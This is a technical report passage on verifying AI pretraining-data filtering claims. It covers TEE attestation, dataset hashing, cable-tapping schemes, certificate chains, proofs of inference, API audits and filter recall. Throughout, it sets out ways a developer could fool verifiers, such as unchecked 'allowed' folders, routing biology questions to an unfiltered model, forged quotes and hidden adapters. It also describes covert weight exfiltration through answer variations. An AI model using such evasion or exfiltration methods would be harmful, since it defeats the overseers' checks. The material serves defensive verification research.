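A zero-knowledge proof of a whole pretraining run would take far more compute than the run itself. If the verifier is willing to trust the hardware, the developer can instead train inside a trusted execution environment and hand over a record signed by the chips. This record covers everything the training program read, so hazardous documents can't be missed by chance, as they can when the verifier replays only a sample of the training steps. A developer that packs its hazardous documents into ten of a million steps has a 90% chance of escaping a check that replays 1% of the steps.

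### How a server signs for a job

Early TEEs protected a single program. Newer ones protect a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual computer whose memory the rest of the server can't read or alter. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a matching protected mode. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, combine an H100 with Intel's version of the confidential virtual machine, called TDX. A job runs as follows:

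1. The Intel processor creates the virtual machine and hashes its starting contents. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The virtual machine gets a signed report from the GPU about its firmware and settings, which shows whether the GPU is in protected mode.
3. The virtual machine hashes the input data as it loads it, runs the job and hashes the output.
4. It passes these hashes to the processor, along with the GPU's report and a random number from whoever requested the job. The processor combines them with the start-up measurement in a single report.
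5. A small Intel program on the same server checks the report and signs it with a key that Intel has certified. The result is called a quote.
6. The verifier checks the signatures using Intel's and NVIDIA's public keys, and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

The random number stops the developer from passing off an old quote as a new one.

A measurement is only a hash, so the verifier has to know which software it stands for. If the source code is public, the verifier can build the software and compare hashes. If the training code is secret, an inspector has to read it and confirm the hash, as with a secret filter.

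A start-up measurement also doesn't automatically cover files that the program opens later. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses software that handles this with a list of files. The measurement includes the hashes of all files listed as "trusted", so nobody can replace them unnoticed. The program can also read files listed as "allowed", but the software doesn't check their contents. A developer could keep its 100,000 hazardous documents in an allowed folder and still get a genuine quote. The verifier therefore has to read the list as well as check the signature.

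### Linking the filter to the training run

To attest a filtering claim, the developer needs a certificate for the filter job and another for the training job.

| | Filter job | Training job |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Hash of the filter program, its word lists and any classifier weights | Hash of the training program and its settings |
| Input | Hash of the raw dataset | Hash of the filtered dataset, hash of the starting weights |
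| Output | Hash of the filtered dataset, number of documents removed | Hash of the final weights |
| Hardware | Start-up measurement and GPU reports | The same, for every server |

The verifier checks that the filter job's output hash equals the training job's input hash. Between the two jobs, the dataset can sit on an ordinary disk under the developer's control. If somebody adds a folder of hazardous papers, the training job will record a different input hash and the certificates won't match. The training job's output hash identifies the trained weights, and a verifier would later check for those weights in the model the developer serves to customers.

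Any step between filtering and training, such as converting the text to tokens, needs its own certificate, whose input hash matches the previous step's output hash. As with the zero-knowledge proof, the developer can avoid these extra certificates by filtering the final tokens.

The filter certificate establishes the exact-output statement, the more expensive of the two to prove in zero knowledge, for little more than the cost of running the filter. A classifier with 1.3 billion weights would need about five GPU-years to read the example corpus, even if the protected mode slowed it by 10%. That would cost about $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, whereas proving the same classifier's scores in zero knowledge would cost about $450 million.

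The training certificate also has to account for the starting weights. If the run begins from random weights, the attested program can generate them itself. If it begins from an existing model, the verifier needs a certificate for that model too.

### Hashing a dataset that doesn't fit in memory

The example corpus fills about 40 terabytes, far more than a server's protected memory, so the training program has to fetch documents from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. Hashing the whole dataset once at the start would not help, because the developer could change the disk's contents before the program reads them.

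Chantasantitam and colleagues use multiset hashing, which hashes each document when the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. A toy version adds the hashes modulo 101. If three documents have the hashes 17, 62 and 41, their sum is 120, which is 19 modulo 101, whatever order the program reads them in. With hashes of realistic length, an added, missing or altered document would change the total. A forger might be able to find other documents with the same simple sum, so real versions combine the hashes more securely.

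If the filter job calculates the same kind of total for its output, the verifier can compare the two totals at the end of training. The multiset hash doesn't allow the short inclusion proofs that a Merkle tree provides, so the filter job could compute both the hash and the Merkle root and put them in the same certificate. This would tie the training run to the developer's published Merkle root.

### Thousands of servers

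Meta's 16,384 GPUs would fill 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. Every server would have its own quote, and every GPU its own report.

Multiset hashing makes one part of this easy, because the verifier can add the totals from all 2,048 servers and check that together they read the filtered dataset and nothing else. For example, if one server reads the documents with hashes 41 and 17, its total is 58. If another reads the document with hash 62, the two totals add up to 120, which is again 19 modulo 101.

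The servers also exchange gradients at every step, and each uses the combined result to update its copy of the weights. One unattested server could add gradients computed from hazardous documents. The totals would still match, because the attested servers would have read only the declared data. Each server therefore has to check the quotes of the servers it communicates with, and accept messages only from those that pass.

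Large runs also stop and restart often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Meta's run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. After each one, the run resumes from a checkpoint, perhaps with some new servers. The checkpoint has been on an untrusted disk, so the servers must confirm that its hash matches the one they recorded when they saved it. They must also restore the document totals from the same moment, or documents they reread after the restart would count twice.

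### Laminator, Atlas and AICert

Duddu and colleagues built Laminator on Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects one program on the main processor. They demonstrated four kinds of attestation, including a proof of training, which ties a model to its training data, architecture and settings. Laminator can combine a quote with certificates from outside bodies about facts the hardware can't measure, such as where the data came from. An inspector's opinion of a filter could be added in the same way.

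According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Laminator works efficiently for classifiers but not for large language models, which need GPUs and use datasets too large for an SGX program's memory. Their successor system covers changes to datasets, pretraining and fine-tuning, and added less than 11% overhead to common operations. They checked its attestation protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws and found none under their assumptions about the attacker.

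*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) focuses on linking the stages of a model's development. Each certificate contains the hashes of the certificates for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back through training and data preparation. The certificates go into an append-only log. All three authors work at Intel Labs, and the prototype uses Intel's TDX hardware.

Atlas was tested on the fine-tuning of two small language models: BERT, which analyses text, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. In these preliminary tests, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%. Both tests started from pretrained models, so the attestation chain did not cover the pretraining data. Atlas also did not yet attest GPUs or coordinate TEEs across several servers.

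Mithril Security, which sells security products for AI, developed AICert with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The tool produces a certificate that ties a model's weights to hashes of its training data and code. It relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that records hashes of a computer's software as it starts up. AICert uses virtual TPMs, which are software versions, so the verifier also has to trust whoever runs that software.

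The version of AICert that Millet describes in *AICert v1.0* covers only fine-tuning, not the data used to train the original model. His claim that AI providers can use it to prove they did not train a model on copyrighted data therefore goes too far. The certificate also contains only hashes, so somebody still has to inspect the data, or run an attested filter on it, to find out what it contains.

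None of these tests comes close to a pretraining run on thousands of GPUs.

### How much slower is protected training?

Data is safe from the server's owner while it is inside a processor or GPU, but it travels between them over exposed connections. The chips therefore encrypt everything they send and check everything they receive. Two studies measured the overhead this adds to training.

| Study | Hardware | Training job | Time compared with unprotected training |
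|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, simulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, simulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, larger messages | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 1.11 times |

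The higher figures come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found an average slowdown of 8.68 times across the six models tested with default settings. Every GPU held a full copy of the model and exchanged gradients with the others in many small messages. On four GPUs, one training step of GPT-2 XL required 1,704 rounds of encryption and checking. Each GPU processed only one text per step, so there was little other work to hide the delay. Sending fewer, larger messages removed most of the slowdown.

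NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption routines. For language models, the times with these routines differed from those on a real H100 by only 1.3% on average. But that comparison used a single GPU, so it did not test the traffic between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested NVIDIA's actual protected mode by switching it on and off on the same server. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in low slowdown figures, but their results are probably the better guide to training on one current server. They found that encrypted traffic between GPUs caused the whole slowdown, while the GPUs calculated as fast as they did with the mode off. Training with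 8-bit numbers, which developers often use to save time, was slower in protected mode than training with 16-bit numbers.

Neither study measured training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that the protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the main processors of both servers. It travels over an encrypted link that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU.

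A rough calculation suggests this could make training take about half as long again if the software couldn't send data while calculating. Suppose a developer spreads each copy of a model with 405 billion weights over 128 GPUs. Each GPU holds about 3.2 billion weights and has to send nearly 13 gigabytes per step to combine its gradients with those from the other copies, which takes about 1.3 seconds. At the speed in the benchmark, 16,384 GPUs would need about 2.5 seconds to calculate a step of 10 million tokens. Other traffic between the servers would add to the delay. A new standard called TDISP would bring network cards inside the protected area and restore direct transfers, but the hardware and drivers for it were not yet available for the benchmark's system.

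The 8% and 11% overheads reported for the attestation tools may be in addition to these slowdowns. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for example, aimed to keep overhead low compared with a job already running in protected mode.

Older GPUs have no protected mode, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which describes a system for training with privacy guarantees, suggests a way to use them. A protected main processor keeps the weights and the optimiser state, sends the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs, and recomputes a random sample of the results. Like replay, this could miss a few false calculations that fall outside the sample.

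### Who holds the keys?

The signatures in a quote lead back to root keys that Intel and NVIDIA control, so the verifier has to trust both companies. If the servers are rented, the verifier may also have to trust the cloud company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Microsoft's and Google's confidential-computing services as essentially joint products of chip makers and cloud operators.

Some developers train their models on chips they designed themselves, so an attestation from those chips would show little to a verifier that doesn't trust the developer. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on chips it designed.

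The signatures may also be weak. Intel's quotes have used a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Valsorda thinks curves of that size are probably broken or much weaker than experts had assumed. Someone who could recover a signing key from its public key could sign quotes for jobs that never ran, without physical access to a server. Until more is known, a verifier should check which signature scheme protects each quote in the chain.

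### When the developer owns the servers

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys and forged attestations, including those that NVIDIA's protected mode depends on (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). Intel repeated its position that such physical attacks are out of scope in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD takes the same view.

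That position is reasonable for the product's usual purpose. A hospital that rents a cloud server wants protection from other customers, hackers and curious staff, and can expect the cloud company to guard its buildings. Someone verifying a filtering claim needs protection from the developer, who may own the building and have months alone with the machines. The designs from Spoczynski and colleagues and from Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave physical attacks out of scope, so their certificates have the same gap.

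The gap remains in newer servers. Intel's announcement covers its Xeon 6 processors, the generation used in the Blackwell benchmark. TDISP would protect data on its way to GPUs and network cards, but it wouldn't defend against attacks on a processor's memory.

Physical guarding helps more. The developer could train in someone else's data centre, where it would need the owner's help to tamper with a server. Or the verifier could post its own inspectors and cameras from the day the servers arrive. The verifier should also keep a list of the guarded servers and accept attestation quotes only from those. Otherwise, the developer could extract a key from an unguarded server and use it to sign quotes for a run that took place elsewhere.

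Attestation from guarded servers may be good enough for an ordinary regulator, because a developer would need help from a chip maker, a cloud company or a guard to fake it. A rival state might well expect to get that help.

### Monitoring the cables instead

If the United States and China agreed to keep certain data out of their models, China would be unlikely to accept an attestation quote that relies on keys held by two American companies. The United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese chip.

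Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers should stop looking for a complex chip that both sides can trust. Others have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

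Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, and proposes to watch the data that enters and leaves the servers:

1. Devices called network taps copy all traffic on the cables in and out of a group of servers, and hash it. The verifier receives only the hashes. The developer keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer brings the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre.
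3. At least three computers in the facility check the data against the hashes and repeat the calculations. The developer trusts one of the computers, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
4. The facility releases a result only if the computers agree.

Both sides need to trust only very simple parts. An optical splitter, for instance, is little more than two fused glass fibres, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. It sends the same light to both sides, so the developer can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the verifier's tap sends out nothing else. The zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues relies on a similar record of network traffic.

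### An empty building with a guarded door

Cankaya's plan checks samples by repeating the calculations. A developer's claim about its data might allow a simpler check. If the servers were empty at the start and the taps recorded everything that came in, any outside document used in training must be in the recording. The verifier could run the declared filter on all the recorded data inside the sealed facility, without repeating any training. It would also have to confirm that the released weights are the ones that came out of the facility.

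To show that the servers are empty, the developer could fill their memory and disks with random data from the verifier, who would then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server that kept a secret folder would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group of servers' memory and hours for their disks. The verifier would also have to ensure that a server couldn't fetch the answers from another machine.

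The check would fail if hazardous text came in disguised. The developer could encrypt the 100,000 documents in the running example and label them as random numbers, or hide them in pictures. The facility would have to reject any data that it couldn't read and account for. An existing model would be especially hard to admit, because it could generate new training text from knowledge stored in its weights, where a text filter can't find it. Guards would also have to search everyone who entered, because the documents take up only about 400 megabytes and would fit on a memory stick.

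The training servers should also handle no customer traffic. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to monitor a data centre's outside connections, but they place no limit on messages hidden in users' inputs. By their worst-case estimate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could also leak about 40 megabits per second through tiny variations in its answers to users, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

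To check individual training steps, the verifier needs the taps to record the traffic between the servers, which is much heavier than a chatbot's questions and answers. Cankaya suggests that the taps could record random samples of this traffic, or the two sides could treat the whole training cluster as one monitored unit. As in the earlier schemes, random samples would probably miss ten false steps in a million.

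The two sides would also have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, since some will come from faulty equipment. If the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse.

### Designs and working parts

Cankaya and colleagues propose a single device that would record network traffic and remove hidden messages from it. Companies already sell many of the parts. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built a switch that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits per second. The proposed device would replace values that a sender can normally choose, such as the port number that labels a connection, with random numbers that both sides generate together, and it would set unused padding to zero. It would also release messages on a fixed schedule and hash their contents.

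So far, they have published a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They expect specialised chips to reach that speed. Storage looks affordable. They estimate that the disks to store a year of outgoing traffic from a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, serving customers at full capacity, would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

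The rest of the system is less advanced. Cankaya calls the overall plan a working draft and invites experts to find its mistakes. Engineers have begun early experiments with wiping memory, but nobody has demonstrated the sealed facility with its three computers. Tapping the heavy traffic inside a training cluster may also not work, because a splitter might leave too little light for connections that fast. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a first version of their monitoring device in a few months.

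## How can a deployed model be tied to the verified training run?

A verified training run ends with a hash of the final weights. The developer still has to show that the deployed model has those weights, or that it was derived from them without introducing hazardous data.

### Weights that anyone can download

Users of an open-weight model can hash the files they downloaded and compare the result with the hash in the training certificate. The two will match only if they cover the same files in the same format. The repository for Llama 3.1 405B holds 2,276 gigabytes, but its weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a hash of the whole repository wouldn't match a hash of the weights alone. The certificate should therefore list a hash for each weight file as published.

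Users also need to know who published the files. Meiklejohn and colleagues built a tool for signing models with Sigstore, a public service for signing open-source software. It works like this:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft, and creates a new pair of keys.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for about 10 minutes, that links the public key to the account.
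3. The publisher hashes the model's files, signs the hash and sends the signature to a public log.
4. The log returns an inclusion proof, which the publisher posts next to the model.

The publisher never needs the private key again, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Users can check that they have the same version as everyone else, and the publisher can watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

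Hashing and signing the Llama repository took 1,941 seconds (about 32 minutes) on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and all but 0.6 seconds of that was hashing. Users have to hash the files again, but checking the signature adds only about 6 milliseconds. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to signing. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, offers another way to sign them, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found it in use for fewer than 2% of models. Sigstore's default signature may also need replacing, because it uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, the size that the events of December 2026 put in doubt.

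A valid signature shows which account published the model files, but a developer could also sign a model trained on a hidden folder of hazardous papers. Only a match with the training certificate ties the files to the filtered data.

### From pretraining to release

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining and then compress it, and every change to the weights changes their hash. Tying the released model to the pretraining certificate therefore requires a chain of certificates, each starting from the weights that the previous one ended with. Spoczynski and colleagues make such a chain a requirement of Atlas, where every change to a model must leave an authenticated record and a verifier must be able to detect stages that were skipped or run in the wrong order.

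| Stage | What it can bring in | What its certificate must record, besides the weights before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | More documents, often chosen for quality | The dataset's root and its filter result |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example questions and answers | The same, plus any model that wrote the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, scores, tool outputs and the model's own answers | The prompts, the scoring program, the tools, and every batch of answers |
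| Distillation | Knowledge from another model | The other model's own chain of certificates |
| Merging | Weights from other models | A chain for every model in the mix, and the formula |
| Quantisation | Sometimes a small sample of text | The method, the sample and the settings |

The first two stages are much like pretraining, so the same methods apply. The datasets are smaller and so easier to check thoroughly, but they often come from other sources. The Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists public web pages as well as data from contractors, users who had opted in, and Anthropic itself. A filter that ran only on a web crawl would miss the last three. A filter designed for scientific papers may also do badly on conversations, where a dangerous detail can appear in one short answer.

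### Data that does not exist yet

In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers become training data, so the developer can't commit to them before training starts.

Before the run, the developer can publish hashes of the starting weights, the prompts, the training code and the program that scores the model's answers. During the run, it can hash each batch of answers before the update that uses them. If the run takes place in attested hardware, the attested program can generate the answers itself, which stops the developer from passing off a hazardous paper as one of them. The program could also apply the declared filter to each answer and discard those that fail.

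Hazardous knowledge could still come in through tools. If the model can search the web during training, it may read papers that the filter removed and then learn from answers based on them. The program should therefore treat every search result as a training document and filter it too.

The scoring program is a narrower route for hazardous information. Suppose it is a neural network trained on unfiltered data, and it marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Each mark carries at most one bit, so 10 million marks carry at most 1.25 megabytes, compared with about 400 megabytes for the hazardous documents in the running example. That is too little to copy all the documents, but a few crucial laboratory conditions would take up far less than a megabyte. A score with written comments could carry much more.

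### Learning from an unfiltered model

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small models that are nearly as good as large ones. A teacher trained on unfiltered data can write text that clearly explains what the filter removed from the student's data. Because that text is new, a non-inclusion proof for each removed paper would still be valid.

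Running the declared filter on the teacher's text would catch openly hazardous content, but perhaps not hazardous facts spread across many harmless-looking answers. In some forms of distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Suppose the text reads "heat the sample to 40 degrees", but the teacher gave 40 a probability of 30% and 55 a probability of 60%. The student learns that 55 is more likely, although that number never appears in the text the filter checks.

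The safest rule is to require a chain of certificates for every teacher model, going back to that model's filtered pretraining data. This would be hard for developers who use other companies' teachers. The rule also can't cover web pages written by unknown models, which can only be filtered like any other page. A developer that can't certify its teachers should limit its claim to the documents it used and avoid saying that the model never learned from the removed material.

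Merging models raises the same problem, even though the merging program reads no documents. In the simplest version, the developer averages the weights of two models: w = (w₁ + w₂)/2. If the second model learned from the hazardous folder, some of that knowledge may survive in the average. A certificate that recorded only the documents used during merging would be accurate, but it would not reveal that the second model had been trained on hazardous data.

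Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. With steps of 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.10. A verifier that has the original weights can usually repeat the conversion and compare hashes. If the weights are secret, an attested program could do the conversion. The verifier should require an exact match, because a developer that could choose whether to round each weight up or down could use those choices to change what the model does.

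### Models that stay on the developer's servers

Most leading models are available only through an interface, so a developer could hold a perfect chain of certificates for one model and answer requests with another. An audit cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that a third of services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models deviated from the published weights. This doesn't suggest that anyone was hiding hazardous training data, since a service can deviate because it compresses the model to save money.

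A developer with attested hardware can bind each answer to the certified weights. The attested program loads the weights, hashes them and creates a signing key inside its protected memory. The attestation quote contains both the hash and the public key. The program then signs every answer, so a customer who has checked the quote once only needs to check the signature on each later answer. Spoczynski and colleagues cite tests in which Intel's protected modes slowed work with models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. These tests are weak evidence about the largest models, which run on many GPUs, but the slowdown is probably far smaller than with any cryptographic proof.

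The drawback, as with attested training, is that the developer may own the servers and extract the keys. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that GPU attestation can't cover models that run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Proving where an answer came from

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that an answer came from committed weights, without relying on the hardware. Until recently, such proofs looked too slow for everyday use. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. That estimate multiplies the time for one pass through the model by the number of tokens, but newer systems prove a whole text at once.

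Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 can generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. The developer must first commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

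Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the same model, so few companies would prove every answer. A developer could instead sign every answer when sending it and later prove a random sample that an auditor chooses. If 1% of answers came from an unfiltered model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At FlashProve's speed, proofs for 300 texts of 1,024 tokens would take about 47 minutes on one H100 and cost less than $2 at $2 per GPU-hour. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computing needed for serving.

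The sample has to include questions that the developer might send to a different model. For example, a developer could use the filtered model for most requests and send only biology questions to the unfiltered one. Auditors who sampled ordinary traffic might never pick an affected answer.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system and explains what FlashProve leaves out. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most probable next token after the given text. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored answer, but against a looser standard. An unfiltered model's answer might meet that standard if it is also fairly plausible under the filtered model. Neither check covers the random choice that most chatbots make between likely tokens.

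Sable checks every token, including the random choices. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, it proved a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the text. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits open-weight models.

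Both systems prove answers from a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most probable token as the original 86.3% of the time, and FlashProve's version differed from its original 6.8% or 9.4% of the time, depending on the text. A company that serves the original model would therefore sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. It could serve the whole-number version instead, but that version needs its own link in the chain of certificates. Anyone can repeat Sable's conversion of an open model and recompute its commitment. If the model is secret, an attested program could read the certified weights and output the commitment that the later proofs use.

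Song's design avoids the conversion. The developer serves the model normally, records its calculations and proves that a random sample of them is correct, allowing for rounding errors. The proof also covers hidden instructions that the developer adds to each request. But with the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the calculations, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. The design is meant to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model. It would be a poor safeguard against a company that lets an unfiltered model supply the few crucial tokens in an answer about biology. Lowering the tolerated share from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6. Most of Song's tests used small models.

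Other methods need less computation because they prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a record of the calculation and reveals only a few parts of it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. But the protocol's security depends on an experimental finding about how well the records separate different models, and each proof includes some of the weights. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server sends compact hashes of values computed inside the model. A verifier that holds the weights can recompute these values to detect changes. A regulator with a copy of a secret model in a secure room could use this method, but the public couldn't.

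### Comparing answers

An auditor without any proof can still send questions to the service and test statistically whether the answers look like those of the certified model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test of this kind from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. The auditor needs a copy of the certified model and does the following:

1. It sends 200 questions and measures how surprising the certified model finds each answer.
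2. It adjusts for the service's temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.
3. It counts the answers that remain very surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would produce.

One audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. Across 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. Earlier tests did worse. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), one well-known test did no better than chance in an experiment where another model wrote only some of the answers, and a difference in the software running the model could cause a false alarm.

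The test is less reliable when the two models are closely related. The researchers also replaced some of Qwen3.8-27B's answers with answers that the previous release gave on the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, they detected none of the cases where 10% of the answers were replaced, and only 7% of those where a quarter were. A filtered model and a copy fine-tuned on the hazardous folder would probably give even more similar answers to everyday questions.

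Auditors could ask about hazardous biology, where the two models ought to differ, but the developer might recognise such questions and send them to the filtered model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic for this reason. An auditor of a filtering claim can't easily follow that advice, because the questions that reveal the difference are unusual.

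| Method | Cost | What the verifier needs | Main weakness for a filtering claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Under 10% in the tests cited above | Trust in the chip maker | The developer may own the servers |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the cost of serving | A commitment to the weights | The whole-number version may differ from the served model |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the cost of computing the text | A commitment to the weights | It can leak secret weights |
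| API-TAIL | Under $0.16 plus a few GPU-minutes per audit | A copy of the certified model | It can miss closely related models |

For a secret model, it would be sensible to combine attestation for every answer with zero-knowledge proofs for a random few. A developer that extracted a signing key could forge the attestations but not the proofs.

### Silent updates

A certificate covers one set of weights, but developers often replace the model behind an interface and keep its name. As the Qwen result suggests, outsiders may not notice the change from the model's answers. An update could add training on undeclared data months after the original model passed every check.

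To prevent this, the developer could log a new certificate before each update goes live and attach the hash of the current weights to every answer. The new certificate needs to cover only the extra training, because the chain of certificates already leads back to pretraining. The developer would also have to commit to the new weights for its inference proofs. At FlashProve's speed, this commitment takes about 39 minutes for a model the size of Maverick, so even weekly updates would be practical.

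LoRA fine-tuning can leave the certified weight files unchanged and store what the model learns in small extra matrices loaded alongside them. The hash of the original weights would then still match the certificate, even if the new matrices encoded information that the filter had removed. The hash attached to each answer therefore has to cover everything the server loads, including these matrices and any hidden instructions.

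### Search tools

A service can also supply hazardous knowledge that its model never learned. Suppose the developer removes the 100,000 hazardous documents from the training data but puts them in the index of the model's search tool. When a user asks about one, the tool fetches it and the model reads it before answering. The filter certificate, the training certificate and the proof of inference would all still be valid. Experiments would be needed to measure how much this access adds to a filtered model's hazardous abilities, but the developer could no longer say that its service lacks the knowledge.

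If the developer owns the index, it can commit to the documents and prove that they pass the declared filter, as it would for training data. It can't do this for the live web, because nobody knows in advance what the pages will contain. An attested program could instead filter each page before the model reads it. Song's proof covers the model's use of such material but explicitly excludes the truth of what an outside tool returns. Showing that the material passed a hazard filter would require a separate check.

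Customers can also connect their own search tools to a model, or paste a paper into the conversation. The developer cannot certify those documents beforehand, so unless it filters everything the model reads, it can truthfully make the claim only about the model's weights.

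## Does proof that a filter ran show that it works?

A developer could prove every link from the raw data to the answer on a customer's screen and still have used a filter that misses most hazardous documents. For filtering to make a model safer, four things have to be true:

- The filter's code ran on the training data.
- The filter classified the documents correctly.
- The finished model lacks the hazardous knowledge.
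- The model still lacks it after someone trains it further.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs of a filter job establish only that the code ran, which may not be enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work by OpenAI researchers who found one implementation of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A certificate for such a filter job could be accurate in every detail even though the filter didn't work.

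### How many hazardous documents get through

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose the raw corpus in the running example has 100,000 hazardous documents and nobody adds any later. A filter with 95% recall removes 95,000 of them and leaves 5,000, or about 5 million tokens. With 98% recall, 2,000 remain. If instead 100,000 hazardous documents got past a filter with 95% recall, the raw corpus must have held 2 million.

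*Deep Ignorance* describes a filter with recall of about 98%. It works in two stages:

1. A program looks for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out from papers on biology related to weapons. It flags any document with at least two of them.
2. A classifier rereads the flagged documents and lets the harmless ones back in.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the first stage flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents. The loosest two-stage version dropped 0.94%.

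In tests, the keyword stage had a precision of 44% to 58%, but more than a third of the test documents were on the target topics, a far larger share than in real corpora. If the strictest version removed 8.42% of the 10 billion documents in the running example, it would discard 842 million to catch 98,000 hazardous ones, a precision of about 0.01%.

Recall also depends on the test documents. In the Anthropic experiment mentioned at the start, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write some. On these, a large model given written instructions had an F1 score of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. When the researchers trained models on filtered data, the small classifier worked well alone, but adding the large model as a second step slightly raised the trained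 model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. A regulator who saw only the F1 scores might have recommended that second step. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

### What filtering does to a model's knowledge

To measure a filter's effect, researchers train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then give both the same test. For the scores in the table, random guessing would get 25%.

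| Study | Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
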